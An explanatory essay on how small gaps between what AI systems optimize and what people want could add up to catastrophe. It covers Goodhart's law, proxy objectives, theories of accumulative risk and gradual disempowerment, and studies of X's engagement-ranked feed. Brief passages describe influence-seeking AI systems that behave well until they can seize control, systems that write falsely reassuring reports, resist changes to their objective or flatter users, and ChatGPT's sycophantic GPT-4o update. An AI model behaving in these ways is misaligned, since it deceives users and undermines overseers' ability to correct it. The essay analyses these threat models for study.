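# Can small mismatches between deployed AI systems and human intent add up to catastrophe?

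## What counts as divergence, compounding and catastrophe

Recommendation feeds, risk scores, hiring software and chatbots all work towards something their makers can measure, which is rarely quite what people want from them. Researchers usually discuss this gap as part of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human intentions or values. Much of that discussion has concerned hypothetical future systems, but LaCroix (2026) points out in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that the gap already appears in systems people use now. Most such gaps are small. Whether they stay local or can build up into a catastrophe depends partly on how we define those terms.

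YouTube's early recommender is an everyday example. It treated a click as a strong sign that the viewer wanted to watch the video. According to YouTube's own account, the company learned in 2011 that this was often wrong. A tennis fan looking for highlights of that year's Wimbledon match would click on a video whose title and thumbnail seemed to offer footage, and find a person in a bedroom talking about the match. The next recommendation led to another fan doing the same. The system was doing well as measured by clicks, but neither the viewer nor the company wanted the result.

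In 2012 YouTube added watch time to its recommendation signals, and views immediately fell by 20%. Watch time was also flawed, because people sometimes stay up late watching videos they later regret. The company therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only time spent on videos rated four or five. A viewer may still be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, so YouTube now demotes such videos regardless of their ratings.

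### Mismatch and whose intent

A mismatch, or divergence, is a gap between what a system does in use and what its makers, its users or the public want from it. In the Wimbledon example, the mismatch hurt both the makers and the users, but their interests often differ.

Navigation apps can give drivers what they ask for while harming the people who live along the route. In January 2018 Leonia, a New Jersey town of about 9,200 people near the George Washington Bridge, barred non-residents from its side streets during the morning and evening commutes, with fines of up to $200. Apps such as Waze had been sending bridge traffic through the town. The police chief cited studies in which more than 2,000 vehicles often came through from a single motorway exit, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New Jersey town closes streets to reduce traffic congestion due to apps*. *Integrating ethical,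 societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) notes that such detours sometimes save drivers a negligible amount of time, while residents get the jams, noise and pollution. It is less clear whether the public loses on balance. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) describes earlier findings as fragmented and contradictory, and its own study of three cities found that the services reduce carbon dioxide emissions when traffic is light.

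LaCroix concludes from such conflicts that a system can be well aligned for one party and misaligned for another, and that the useful question is therefore whether it is aligned enough, for whom, and with what sacrifices. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes eight kinds of misalignment among four parties: the AI agent, the user, the developer and society. Six of them favour one party disproportionately, to another's detriment. Leonia's traffic would be a case of favouring the user over society. The other two harm the user or society and benefit nobody. The bedroom tennis videos roughly fit here, if the views their uploaders got don't count as a benefit.

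One of the eight kinds, a system that serves the developer at the user's expense, matters especially for companies that earn money from attention. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, cites Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling's observation that standard accounts of the alignment problem have tended to leave this kind out. Such a mismatch need not be an accident, since managers may know what a system does to its users and keep it running. Intentions can also be faulty even when clearly expressed, as *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) points out, so a system can do exactly what a company intended and still be mismatched with everyone else.

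Mismatch differs from deliberate misuse, in which a person turns a system to harmful ends, as when a hacker uses a chatbot to help attack a power station. It also differs from a plain malfunction, in which a system fails at the task it is measured on, as when a recommender returns a blank page. Published reports use these terms differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a malfunction as any failure to operate as the developer or user intended, which includes many mismatches. Its term "misalignment" is closer to mismatch as defined here, since the intentions and values involved can be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) uses "misalignment" more narrowly, for harm that an AI system knowingly causes against its developer's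 intent. It classes harm that the system causes unknowingly as a mistake, and gives the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance.

### Proxy objectives and Goodhart's law

In the YouTube example, clicks were a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that a system pursues or predicts in place of what people care about. Designers use proxies because the real goal is often impossible to write down or observe. But once somebody optimizes a proxy, it tends to stop tracking the real goal. This is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who proposed a version of it in 1975. The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

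El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, explain the effect with a simple model. Let the measure M equal the true goal G plus some error ξ:

M = G + ξ

Anyone who picks the options with the highest measure M will pick some because the goal G is high and others because the error ξ is high. The more selective the choice, the more the errors matter. The effect depends on how common very large errors are. If errors follow a bell curve, on which extreme values are very rare, the correlation between measure and goal weakens slowly among the top scorers. If very large errors are more common than very large values of the goal, the correlation can turn negative, and further optimization then does harm. The paper uses "weak" Goodhart for the case where further optimization is useless and "strong" Goodhart for the case where it is harmful.

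With the troublesome kind of error and a correlation of 0.99 between measure and goal, selecting fewer than the top 14% of options can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. With bell-curve errors and a correlation of 0.99, the paper's approximate formula puts the limit at about one option in fifty billion. A recommender that picks a screenful of videos out of billions is very selective, so the kind of error in its measure matters a great deal.

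This model assumes that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, find that dropping this assumption does not change the kind of effect when extreme values of both the error and the goal are rare. They also give an example in which large errors are common and over-optimization sets in. Goodhart's law is therefore a tendency, and some proxies still track the goal well when heavily optimized.

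The model also leaves out some of the ways in which a proxy can fail. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes a list of four by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, and a video site could run into all of them:

- The measure contains error, so the most-clicked videos include many whose clicks overstate their worth.
- The relationship changes at the extremes. Twenty minutes of viewing may be a good sign and six hours a bad one.
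- The measure does not cause the goal. Playing the next video automatically raises watch time without making any video better.
- People game the measure, as uploaders did with the misleading titles that, by YouTube's account, left viewers frustrated.

### Five routes from small harms to large ones

*Addition* is harm that grows only because a system with a small error rate serves a very large number of people. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. On a service of that size, an error that affects one user in 10,000 reaches 120,000 people. That may be a serious wrong, but the harms are separate. Bad advice to one user does not make the next user's advice worse, and halving the number of users would halve the number of victims.

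*Shared error* is the same mistake made in many places at once because they use the same system or similar ones. If every bank in a city licenses the same credit model, an applicant it misjudges cannot get a loan by going to another bank. Suppose five banks each wrongly reject a tenth of sound applicants. If their errors are independent, one sound applicant in 100,000 is rejected by all five, but if they share a model, one in ten is. The average error rate is the same in both cases, but with a shared model the errors all fall on the same people.

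*Feedback* is a process in which a system's outputs change its later inputs, so that an error sustains or enlarges itself. LaCroix gives the example of predictive policing. Software trained on arrest records sends patrols to heavily policed districts, the patrols make more arrests there, and the new records appear to confirm the forecast. If each turn of a loop returns less than the whole previous error, the total error eventually levels off. It reaches twice the original error if each turn returns half, and ten times if each turn returns nine tenths. If each turn returns the whole error or more, the total keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it. The strength of a loop therefore matters as well as its existence. Developers can easily miss feedback because a test on a fixed set of data contains no loop. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a user whose tastes shifted in response to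 recommendations, and found that strong Goodhart effects could appear even in that simple setting.

A *cascade* is a failure in one system that sets off failures in others connected to it. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) compares this to failures in an electrical grid, where the loss of one power station can cause others to fail.

*Loss of resilience* is a decline in a society's ability to notice and correct errors and recover from shocks. If an agency replaces its experienced caseworkers with software, it has nobody left who would recognize a series of wrong decisions. This is the hardest of the five to measure, because the weakness may stay hidden until a shock occurs. It may also be the most important, since much of what limits the other four is people noticing and correcting errors.

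Several of these routes can combine, as in Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, where many smaller AI harms weaken society until a trigger causes irreversible collapse.

### Grades of harm

Large-scale harm affects many people while society continues to function. A catastrophe is harm on the scale of a whole society or larger, from which recovery is possible. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an irreversible collapse or loss of human potential. This last definition follows the philosopher Toby Ord, whose usage Kasirzadeh adopts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a broader definition that covers all intelligent life originating on Earth.

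Evidence for one grade is not evidence for the next, because each step up requires something new to happen. Hospitals, courts and food supplies carry on if 120,000 people scattered across the world receive bad advice. To become a catastrophe, the separate injuries would have to interact, or together damage an institution that everyone depends on. An existential catastrophe also requires that recovery fail, and societies have recovered from severe losses. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people without ending any of the countries it struck. Even an excellent study showing that a feed harmed a million users would not establish either of these steps.

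A record of modest harms does not prove safety either. Kasirzadeh argues that complex systems can have thresholds, beyond which a small disturbance causes a sudden and much larger change. If society has such thresholds, the harms seen so far may be a poor guide to the harms after society crosses one.

Shah and colleagues are more reassuring about mistakes. They argue that testing and other ordinary safety engineering have made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely and should work about as well for AI mistakes, though they add that severe harm is a very high bar. Their argument covers damage caused directly by a short sequence of outputs. Harms that arise among many people, organizations and AI systems, with no single one at fault, they call structural risks, which they consider much harder for a developer to address and leave outside their paper. Much of the harm that spreads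 through feedback or loss of resilience would be structural in this sense, so their reassurance does not extend to it. The better-known fear is the decisive hypothesis, in which a very powerful system abruptly causes an existential catastrophe, and this does not require harm to build up through the lower grades first.

### Which cases test which routes

Seven documented cases test the five routes, some much better than others. Not all are clear examples of mismatch. Governments ran the Dutch and Australian benefit programmes, and Knight Capital's trading losses began with a faulty software release, which is closer to a malfunction than a mismatch. All seven came to light, so they are weak evidence about mismatches nobody has noticed.

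| Case | Routes | What it can help to answer |
|---|---|---|
| X's feed algorithm | Feedback, loss of resilience | Does the ranking shift political attitudes, and do people then choose different things to read? |
| Facebook and Instagram | Addition, feedback | Do publishers change what they post to suit the ranking? |
| Benefit enforcement in the Netherlands and Australia | Shared error, loss of resilience | What happens when a state misjudges many households in the same way? |
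| Risk scores in courts and hospitals | Shared error, feedback | Does a flawed proxy repeat its error across institutions and colour later data? |
| Hiring software | Shared error | Do the same applicants meet rejection at many employers? |
| The GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users | Addition, feedback | How far does one flawed release reach, and did users' own approval help to cause it? |
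| Automated trading in 2010 and 2012 | Cascade | How far does one program's failure spread, and what stops it? |

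## Arguments that small mismatches can grow into catastrophe

Anyone who expects a catastrophe from small mismatches has to explain what makes them grow and why nobody stops them in time. The explanations range from a theorem about incomplete objectives to a forecast in which every AI system does its job and people still lose control of their society. They draw on the five routes to different degrees, and none measures how likely catastrophe is.

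### An objective that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a designer, "the human", who cares about several features of the world but can name only some of them to an AI system, "the robot". The human's utility, which measures how good a state of the world is, rises with every feature. All the features draw on a limited resource, so beyond some point the robot can raise one only by lowering another. The robot indefinitely pursues an objective that covers only the features the human named.

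Their example is a recommender whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users' attention and screen space are finite. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer includes only revenue and engagement quality in the objective. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The same thing happens whichever two of the four features the designer includes.

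Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the process settles, every feature missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible value. If an unlisted feature were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise a listed feature. That would increase its score, so the process would not yet have settled. This need not be a disaster, because the minimum may be tolerable.

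Their main theorem gives conditions under which utility can fall below any given level. U(s) is the utility of a state s, and C(s) ≤ 0 is the limit on resources. For every level u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u must be compact, that is, closed and bounded. Loosely, a state pushed too far in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable. At least one unlisted feature must also be able to fall far enough for its loss to outweigh the gains elsewhere. Diminishing returns, with some technical assumptions, are enough to make the set compact. Under these conditions, the result holds for any objective that omits a feature, however the robot optimizes it.

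A smaller example shows how much depends on these conditions. A system splits ten units of a resource between a, which it can measure, and b, which it cannot. The true value is ln(a) + ln(b), where ln is the natural logarithm, but the system maximizes a.

| a (measured) | b (left out) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
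| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

As the system raises a from 2 to 5, true value increases, and a company that checked its results at that point would conclude that the measure was working. Value then declines, and at a = 8 it is back where it began. The last small gains in a do the most harm. Going from 9.9 to 9.99 raises the measure by less than 1% but lowers true value by about 2.3 units. Each further tenfold cut in b lowers it by about the same amount, so value falls without limit as b approaches zero.

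Suppose the system and its objective stay the same, but something prevents b from falling below 2. Value then ends at 2.77, compared with 3.22 at the best split. The outcome also depends on how badly people need b. If the true value were √a + √b, losing b entirely would reduce it only from 4.47 to 3.16. So the loss is unlimited only if people cannot do without the thing left out and nothing protects it. A law, an editor, or a competitor to which unhappy users can move might protect it. Whether anything protects what a news feed leaves out is a factual question that no theorem can settle.

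One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is a robot that leaves every unlisted feature unchanged, so that any gain on the objective is a real gain. Such a robot is hard to build because the unlisted features are presumably numerous and nobody knows all of them.

The other remedy is for the human to revise the objective at regular intervals. This achieves nothing in the worst case, where the robot will destroy a great deal of an unlisted feature for a tiny gain elsewhere. Such a robot does harm from the first moment, and the only safe policy is to switch it off at once. The remedy therefore requires an added assumption that the robot is efficient, meaning that it sacrifices unlisted features only to benefit listed ones. The human can then list whichever features matter most at the time, let the robot improve them for a while, and change the list before the gains turn into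 losses. This guarantees improvement as long as the robot changes the world slowly relative to how quickly people react, and does not interfere with their changing its objective. In the model, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state.

YouTube's moves from clicks to watch time and then to viewers' ratings look like the second remedy in practice. They also show that the remedy depends on somebody watching b.

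### A society steered by what it can measure

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that this watching could break down. He says trial and error works well for goals that people can measure easily and quickly. A campaign can try many ways of persuading Bob to vote for Alice and keep the ones that work, but it can't use the same method to help Bob decide whether Alice would help create the kind of society he wants. A police force can reduce reported crime more easily than it can prevent crime. Institutions already tend to pursue the measurable version of a goal. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between that version and the goal itself, because it can search through far more strategies than people could try.

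He then describes how pursuing each proxy goes wrong over time. Profit at first reflects the value companies deliver to consumers, but eventually most of it comes from manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Police forces reduce complaints and make the public feel safer, but they come to do so by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. Legislators pass laws that seem to help their constituents, and eventually the easiest way to make laws seem helpful is to weaken people's ability to perceive the problems.

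Christiano acknowledges that complaints about bad metrics are old. The more important part of his account explains how people lose the ability to correct them. For a while, people recognize each problem, improve the proxy and impose restrictions. As the systems grow more complex, fixing them becomes too hard for human reasoning and requires trial and error, which again has to aim at something measurable. In the example above, the person who used to look at b now reads a report about b, written by a system that scores well when the report is reassuring. The combined effect of millions of optimizers with simple goals then works against large attempts at reform. States that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Many people sense that something has gone wrong, but they are also getting richer, and informed people still disagree. In this scenario, which Christiano calls "going out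 with a whimper", humans end up unable to influence the direction of their society.

The second half of the essay describes a more sudden catastrophe. Training might produce systems that seek influence, and these would behave well as long as doing so gained them more influence. Once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack could set off a chain of such failures. This scenario requires systems that understand their situation and act strategically, not just systems with a slightly wrong objective, so it is closer to the decisive hypothesis.

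Christiano presents this as a forecast, without data or probabilities. The "whimper" is also hard to test, because we would also expect growing wealth and unresolved arguments about technology in a healthy society. His claim that correction stops working is the easiest to test. If people keep finding and fixing bad proxies about as fast as companies introduce them, the process stalls early.

### The accumulative hypothesis

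Kasirzadeh examines how many separate harms affect a society's ability to withstand shocks. She draws on systems analysis, which studies how interacting parts produce effects that none would produce alone, and sets out a sequence of stages.

1. *Perturbation.* Something goes wrong locally. A model has a bug, or its objective is slightly misspecified.
2. *Propagation.* The error travels along existing connections, for example when several models learn from the same corrupted data.
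3. *Amplification.* Other systems build on the faulty output and make the error larger, or it returns to its origin through a loop. Kasirzadeh's political example is surveillance. Governments watch their citizens more closely, citizens resist, governments respond with still more surveillance, and democratic institutions weaken.
4. *Threshold.* The whole system reaches a critical point and changes abruptly, much as glass under rising pressure suddenly shatters.

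Kasirzadeh's definition of the hypothesis also includes a trigger for the catastrophe. Once small problems have accumulated, a modest shock may be enough, and it may come from outside. She compares the process to climate change, where individually minor emissions of greenhouse gas add up to a major effect.

Her illustration is set in 2040, when AI assistants and internet-connected household devices are everywhere. Deepfakes and personalized propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Networks of hijacked devices attack power grids, and private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Democracies have adopted the mass surveillance once associated with authoritarian states. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split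 into a US-led bloc and a China-centred one.

An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that AI had already destabilized, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to work together to restore order. In the turmoil, once-minor errors in AI systems become serious and spread to healthcare and communications. Each government is too absorbed in its own crisis to coordinate a response with the others, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

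Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that no earlier civilization was as tightly connected as the present one, and cites the covid-19 pandemic, in which a local outbreak quickly disrupted economies and supply chains around the world. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread fast, but the same connected world recovered from it, so it gives little support to the idea that the damage would be permanent.

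The other objection is that the hypothesis is too complex to be useful, since nobody could track the combined effect of so many small disruptions. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity an advantage, because people can use a model that includes the connections between sectors to decide what to monitor, and researchers could refine it with simulations. But monitoring helps only if people know which readings are dangerous. She lists factors to consider when setting a threshold, including historical precedents and expert opinion, and leaves the actual values to later work. Without those values, we can't use the hypothesis to judge how near society is to a threshold, or whether it has one.

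The 2040 scenario also only partly supports the danger of subtle mismatch. Its trigger is an orchestrated attack, and much of the build-up is also misuse, including the propaganda, the hijacked devices and the engineered pathogens. The surveillance systems do what governments want, and the automation that eliminates jobs works as its buyers intended. The mismatches are that recommenders with built-in AI assistants put steady manipulative pressure on users, trading systems interact in ways that amplify volatility, and small errors that people had tolerated become dangerous in a crisis. Without the attackers, these would leave society more fragile but still functioning. The scenario better supports another of Kasirzadeh's claims, that researchers who study AI's social harms and those who study existential risk should not work in isolation from each other.

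### Rare failures and aligned parts

Großmann (November 2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that better engineering of each system would not be enough to solve these problems. One reason is that rare failures add up at scale. The paper also suggests that failures could multiply. A system able to copy itself could spread one deviation to many others, and competition could favour systems that perform better at the expense of alignment.

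The paper also collects mathematical results showing that no general procedure can certify that a sufficiently expressive AI system will stay aligned in every situation it might encounter. Großmann notes that these are worst-case results and that narrow, well-specified objectives can be achieved under restricted conditions. The results don't establish how often real systems fail or how much damage they do.

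The claim that alignment does not carry over from parts to wholes matters more for the growth of small harms. In an experiment by Shen and colleagues that the paper cites, organizations of several AI agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. The underlying models had all been trained to follow the constitution of Claude, a set of principles written by its developer, Anthropic. In another experiment, talking privately sometimes led agents with a shared cooperative objective to pursue conflicting goals and reduced the group's performance. As Großmann concedes, none of these studies shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned, so some of the trouble may have come from the agents themselves.

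A simpler example in the paper avoids this difficulty. Many public bodies rely on comments, applications and legal filings taking effort to write. An AI assistant that helps one resident object to a planning decision does what both the resident and its developer want. If a million assistants do the same, they can overwhelm an office set up to handle the number of objections people would write without AI, even though no assistant has made a mistake.

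Some researchers regard AI as a normal technology, whose effects people and institutions will continue to mediate. Großmann replies that institutions also change as they adapt to new capabilities and incentives, and that this can create new risks. But adaptation can also remove risks. The planning office, for example, could limit submissions or use its own software to group similar ones. As in Christiano's account, the outcome depends on whether such repairs keep pace with the problems.

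### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could permanently lose influence if AI becomes a more competitive substitute for their labour and judgment in almost every role. This could happen without any system being faulty or any AI trying to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also cannot run without people, so neglecting people harms the systems themselves. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate how much this dependence protects people, because nobody has ever seen a society without it. In the two-variable example, this dependence would keep b from falling below 2.

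The dependence is clearest in the economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and most consumers have money because they are paid to work. According to figures the paper cites, labour's share of GDP had stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI does the work, then by default money no longer goes mainly to workers, and production no longer follows their preferences. This can happen without any company wanting it, because a company that keeps humans in charge of every decision loses business to rivals that don't.

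States depend on people to pay taxes and to serve as officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. Governments that live on oil revenue already have less need to listen to their citizens. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies, with automated police and armed forces, would have even less need to.

Cultures have had a similar limit, because an idea that ruined the communities that adopted it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems can create and spread ideas among themselves, a destructive idea could survive without healthy human believers.

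Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one of these systems to correct the others often shifts the burden. If the state supports everyone who has lost their job, people come to depend on it just as it stops needing them. Companies that grow rich from AI can also spend money to shape law and public opinion. People might stay comfortable, or even become wealthier, while a shrinking part of the economy responded to what they wanted. In a worse case, they could no longer afford land, energy or other necessities.

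All of this could happen while each AI system followed its instructions. The company that deploys a system and the customer both get what they asked for, but the mismatch is with the public as a whole. Training individual systems to obey their developers therefore would not prevent it. According to the paper, nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing it.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), an online critique, accepts the argument about what once limited culture but doubts that all humans would lose power. Kulveit replied in the comments.

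On the economy, the critic pointed out that if wages vanish, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. AI could invest on their behalf, and governments could tax AI systems' earnings. Kulveit replied that ownership lasts only as long as a state enforces it, so this solution relies more on the state just as its reasons to care about citizens are weakening. People may also own an income only in name. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue on behalf of His Majesty, who has almost no say in how the government spends it. The critic answered that property already depends completely on the state, and did not see why that dependence would increase.

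The critic also expected people with money to decide which culture succeeds, since they would pay for it. Kulveit objected that culture largely determines what people want to pay for. His example is political debate on Twitter, where people in India and Pakistan with very little money run anonymous accounts that influence wealthy and powerful Americans. The critic noted that humans would still own the AI systems that produced the culture.

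They disagree most about the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies. According to the critique, these people will see their own loss of power approaching if their AI systems are honest with them, and there are few enough of them to coordinate against it. On this view, extreme concentration of power among humans is much more likely than the disempowerment of everyone. Kulveit doubts that such people control their institutions even now, and expects a government's AI to serve the government rather than whoever nominally leads it. He again cites the British monarchy, whose power is now only formal. Another commenter pointed out that the English rebelled against Charles I and beheaded him, and later overthrew James II, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual drift.

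The critic guesses that universal disempowerment with the technical alignment problem solved is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The critic acknowledges having spent only a couple of days on the subject, so the estimate has little support. The distinction between universal disempowerment and concentrated power still matters because, although most people would be powerless in both cases, a small group of humans in control could later change course.

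*Disagreement over whether people would resist.* The critique adds that a slow process gives people time to understand it and respond, with help from capable AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes a sociological version of this objection to both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues. It argues that in their scenarios feedback only ever makes things worse, the public looks on passively, and AI spreads at about the same pace everywhere. But people have resisted new technology before. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike for rules on the use of AI. The European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI differently, so any loss of human influence would probably proceed at different speeds and might reverse in some places.

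The criticism is mostly fair but slightly overstated. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative path includes local recoveries during the decline, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolt, though they fear that AI-equipped security forces could suppress it. Resistance also doesn't guarantee safety. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and the paper predicts that the mere anticipation of very advanced AI could cause serious social conflict. A backlash could slow a harmful process, or it could become one of the shocks that a weakened society fails to withstand.

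*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* tries to build the most convincing form of the argument it criticizes, and this version depends on small mismatches. The AI systems do not seek power, but they are slightly untruthful in ways that customers like, flattering them and playing down long-term dangers. Companies that offer more truthful systems lose business because the market responds to what pleases users now. Governments prefer systems that justify their competitive choices. By the time warnings are needed, few people are using a system that would give them, and those who do cannot convince the rest.

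The critic found this more persuasive than expected but still thought it unlikely on the scale described. One reason is that companies and their employees would have strong reasons to want truthful systems for their own use. Another is that training a system to be truthful where people can check its answers might make it truthful elsewhere.

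## The feed algorithm of X: engagement, values and political attitudes

Several of the arguments that small mismatches add up depend on feedback. A social media feed is an obvious place to look for it, because what people do with today's posts affects which posts they see tomorrow. X, called Twitter until July 2023, is convenient to study because it has published much of its ranking code and because its users could choose between two feeds in 2023. The "Following" feed showed posts from accounts the user followed, newest first. The default "For you" feed reordered those posts, left some out and added others from accounts the user didn't follow. Researchers could therefore compare what the algorithm showed people with what they would have seen without it.

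### How engagement ranking works

Engagement ranking orders a feed by how likely the user is to click, reply, share or keep watching. The documentation that X (2026) published with its code sets out the steps for the "For you" feed. The system collects candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from the rest of the network. A machine learning model then uses the person's past likes, replies and shares to estimate how likely they are to take each of many possible actions on each post. Some of these actions are welcome to X, such as liking, replying or following the author. Others are unwelcome, such as muting the author or reporting the post. Every action has a weight, positive for the welcome ones and negative for the rest, and a post's score is the weighted sum of the probabilities:

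Score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

After some adjustments, the system shows the posts with the highest scores. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code as of August 2026, it chooses from a few thousand candidates to fill 35 places. The walk-through lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link and −234 for reporting the post.

Suppose a user supports a plan to close the city centre to cars. Post A comes from a cycling group the user follows and has photographs of a newly pedestrianized street. Post B comes from a commentator the user does not follow and calls supporters of the plan spoiled children. The probabilities below are invented, and the example includes only likes and replies.

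| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (photographs) | 20% | 1% | 0.5 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.15 |
| B (insult) | 1% | 6% | 0.5 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.06 = 0.305 |

The user is twenty times as likely to like A, but B has twice the score. X multiplies the score of a post from an account the user does not follow by 0.75, which reduces B's score to about 0.23, still higher than A's. The reply term is the same whether a reply thanks the author or insults them.

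The negative weights give some protection. If the model predicted a one-in-a-thousand chance that the user would report B, B would lose 0.234 points before the discount and fall well below A. So B outranks A only for users who argue with such posts and don't report them. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the weights also partly make up for how rare each action is, so giving a reply ten times the weight of a like does not mean that X values one reply as much as ten likes.

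X changes the weights from time to time. Social Media Today reported that in 2023, the year of two of the studies described here, a reply had a weight of 13.5, and a reply that the post's author then engaged with had a weight of 75. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute that no major platform had published such a formula before. He also pointed out that the code does not show why a particular post reached a particular person, or how users and the algorithm influence each other over time, which researchers can learn only from experiments.

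### Whether users want what the ranking selects

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). They collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed, then shuffled the two sets together. For each tweet, participants answered questions about the author's emotions, their own emotions, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

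Milli and colleagues found that the algorithm selected angrier tweets than the unranked feed showed. The difference was 0.47 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the answers varied in the unranked feed, and 0.75 for political tweets alone. The selected tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading them, people felt worse about the other side by 0.17 standard deviations and slightly better about their own.

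Users rated tweets in the ranked feed slightly higher than those in the unranked feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the ranked feed's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the unranked feed's. On this evidence, the mismatch is modest and mostly confined to politics. It is also a mismatch with users more than with the company, because people had spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed in Twitter's own A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product.

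The obvious fix is to rank by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by choosing the ten tweets each user had rated highest of the twenty or so collected. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but nearly all the improvement came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Breaking ties between equally rated tweets in favour of less hostile ones largely avoided this. People may also choose differently for others than for themselves. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults who built an ideal news feed for an imaginary person prioritised accuracy and diversity.

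The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and the survey covered a single point in time. It also could not show why the ranking departs from people's preferences. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined that question in a later study of X, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. In September and October 2024 they surveyed 715 American users about 19 basic values, such as tolerance, tradition and pleasure, and compared each person's answers with the values expressed in the posts of both feeds.

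People mostly followed accounts that shared their values, but the algorithm was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with those values. In an article that Stuff republished, three of the researchers report that the algorithm tended to promote posts about upholding tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, and to demote posts about caring for others and protecting nature. The promoted content was more than four times as misaligned with Democrats' values as with Republicans'.

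Their explanation matches the cycling example. Most users liked and reposted things they agreed with, but replied to things they objected to. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), yet they had an outsized influence on what the algorithm showed next. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* quotes Epstein as saying that platforms rely on engagement because it is easy to measure. Engagement is a proxy, and it fails here as Goodhart's law predicts.

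Epstein and colleagues also describe "runaway feedback loops of increasing value misalignment". The observational study supports this claim less strongly than it supports the mismatch itself. It shows that people reply to what they dislike and that the feed contains more of it, but a runaway loop would also require the mismatch to keep growing for the same users. The difference between the parties may also have other causes. Epstein told 404 Media that there might be more right-wing content on X, in which case some of the mismatch for Democrats would come from what is posted rather than from their own replies.

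*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment in which users set how strongly their feeds should favour each value. The researchers compared 188 of the resulting feeds with the original engagement-ranked feeds using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two lists have the same order, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. The average was 0.06, so a post's position in the engagement ranking was almost no help in predicting its position under the user's chosen values.

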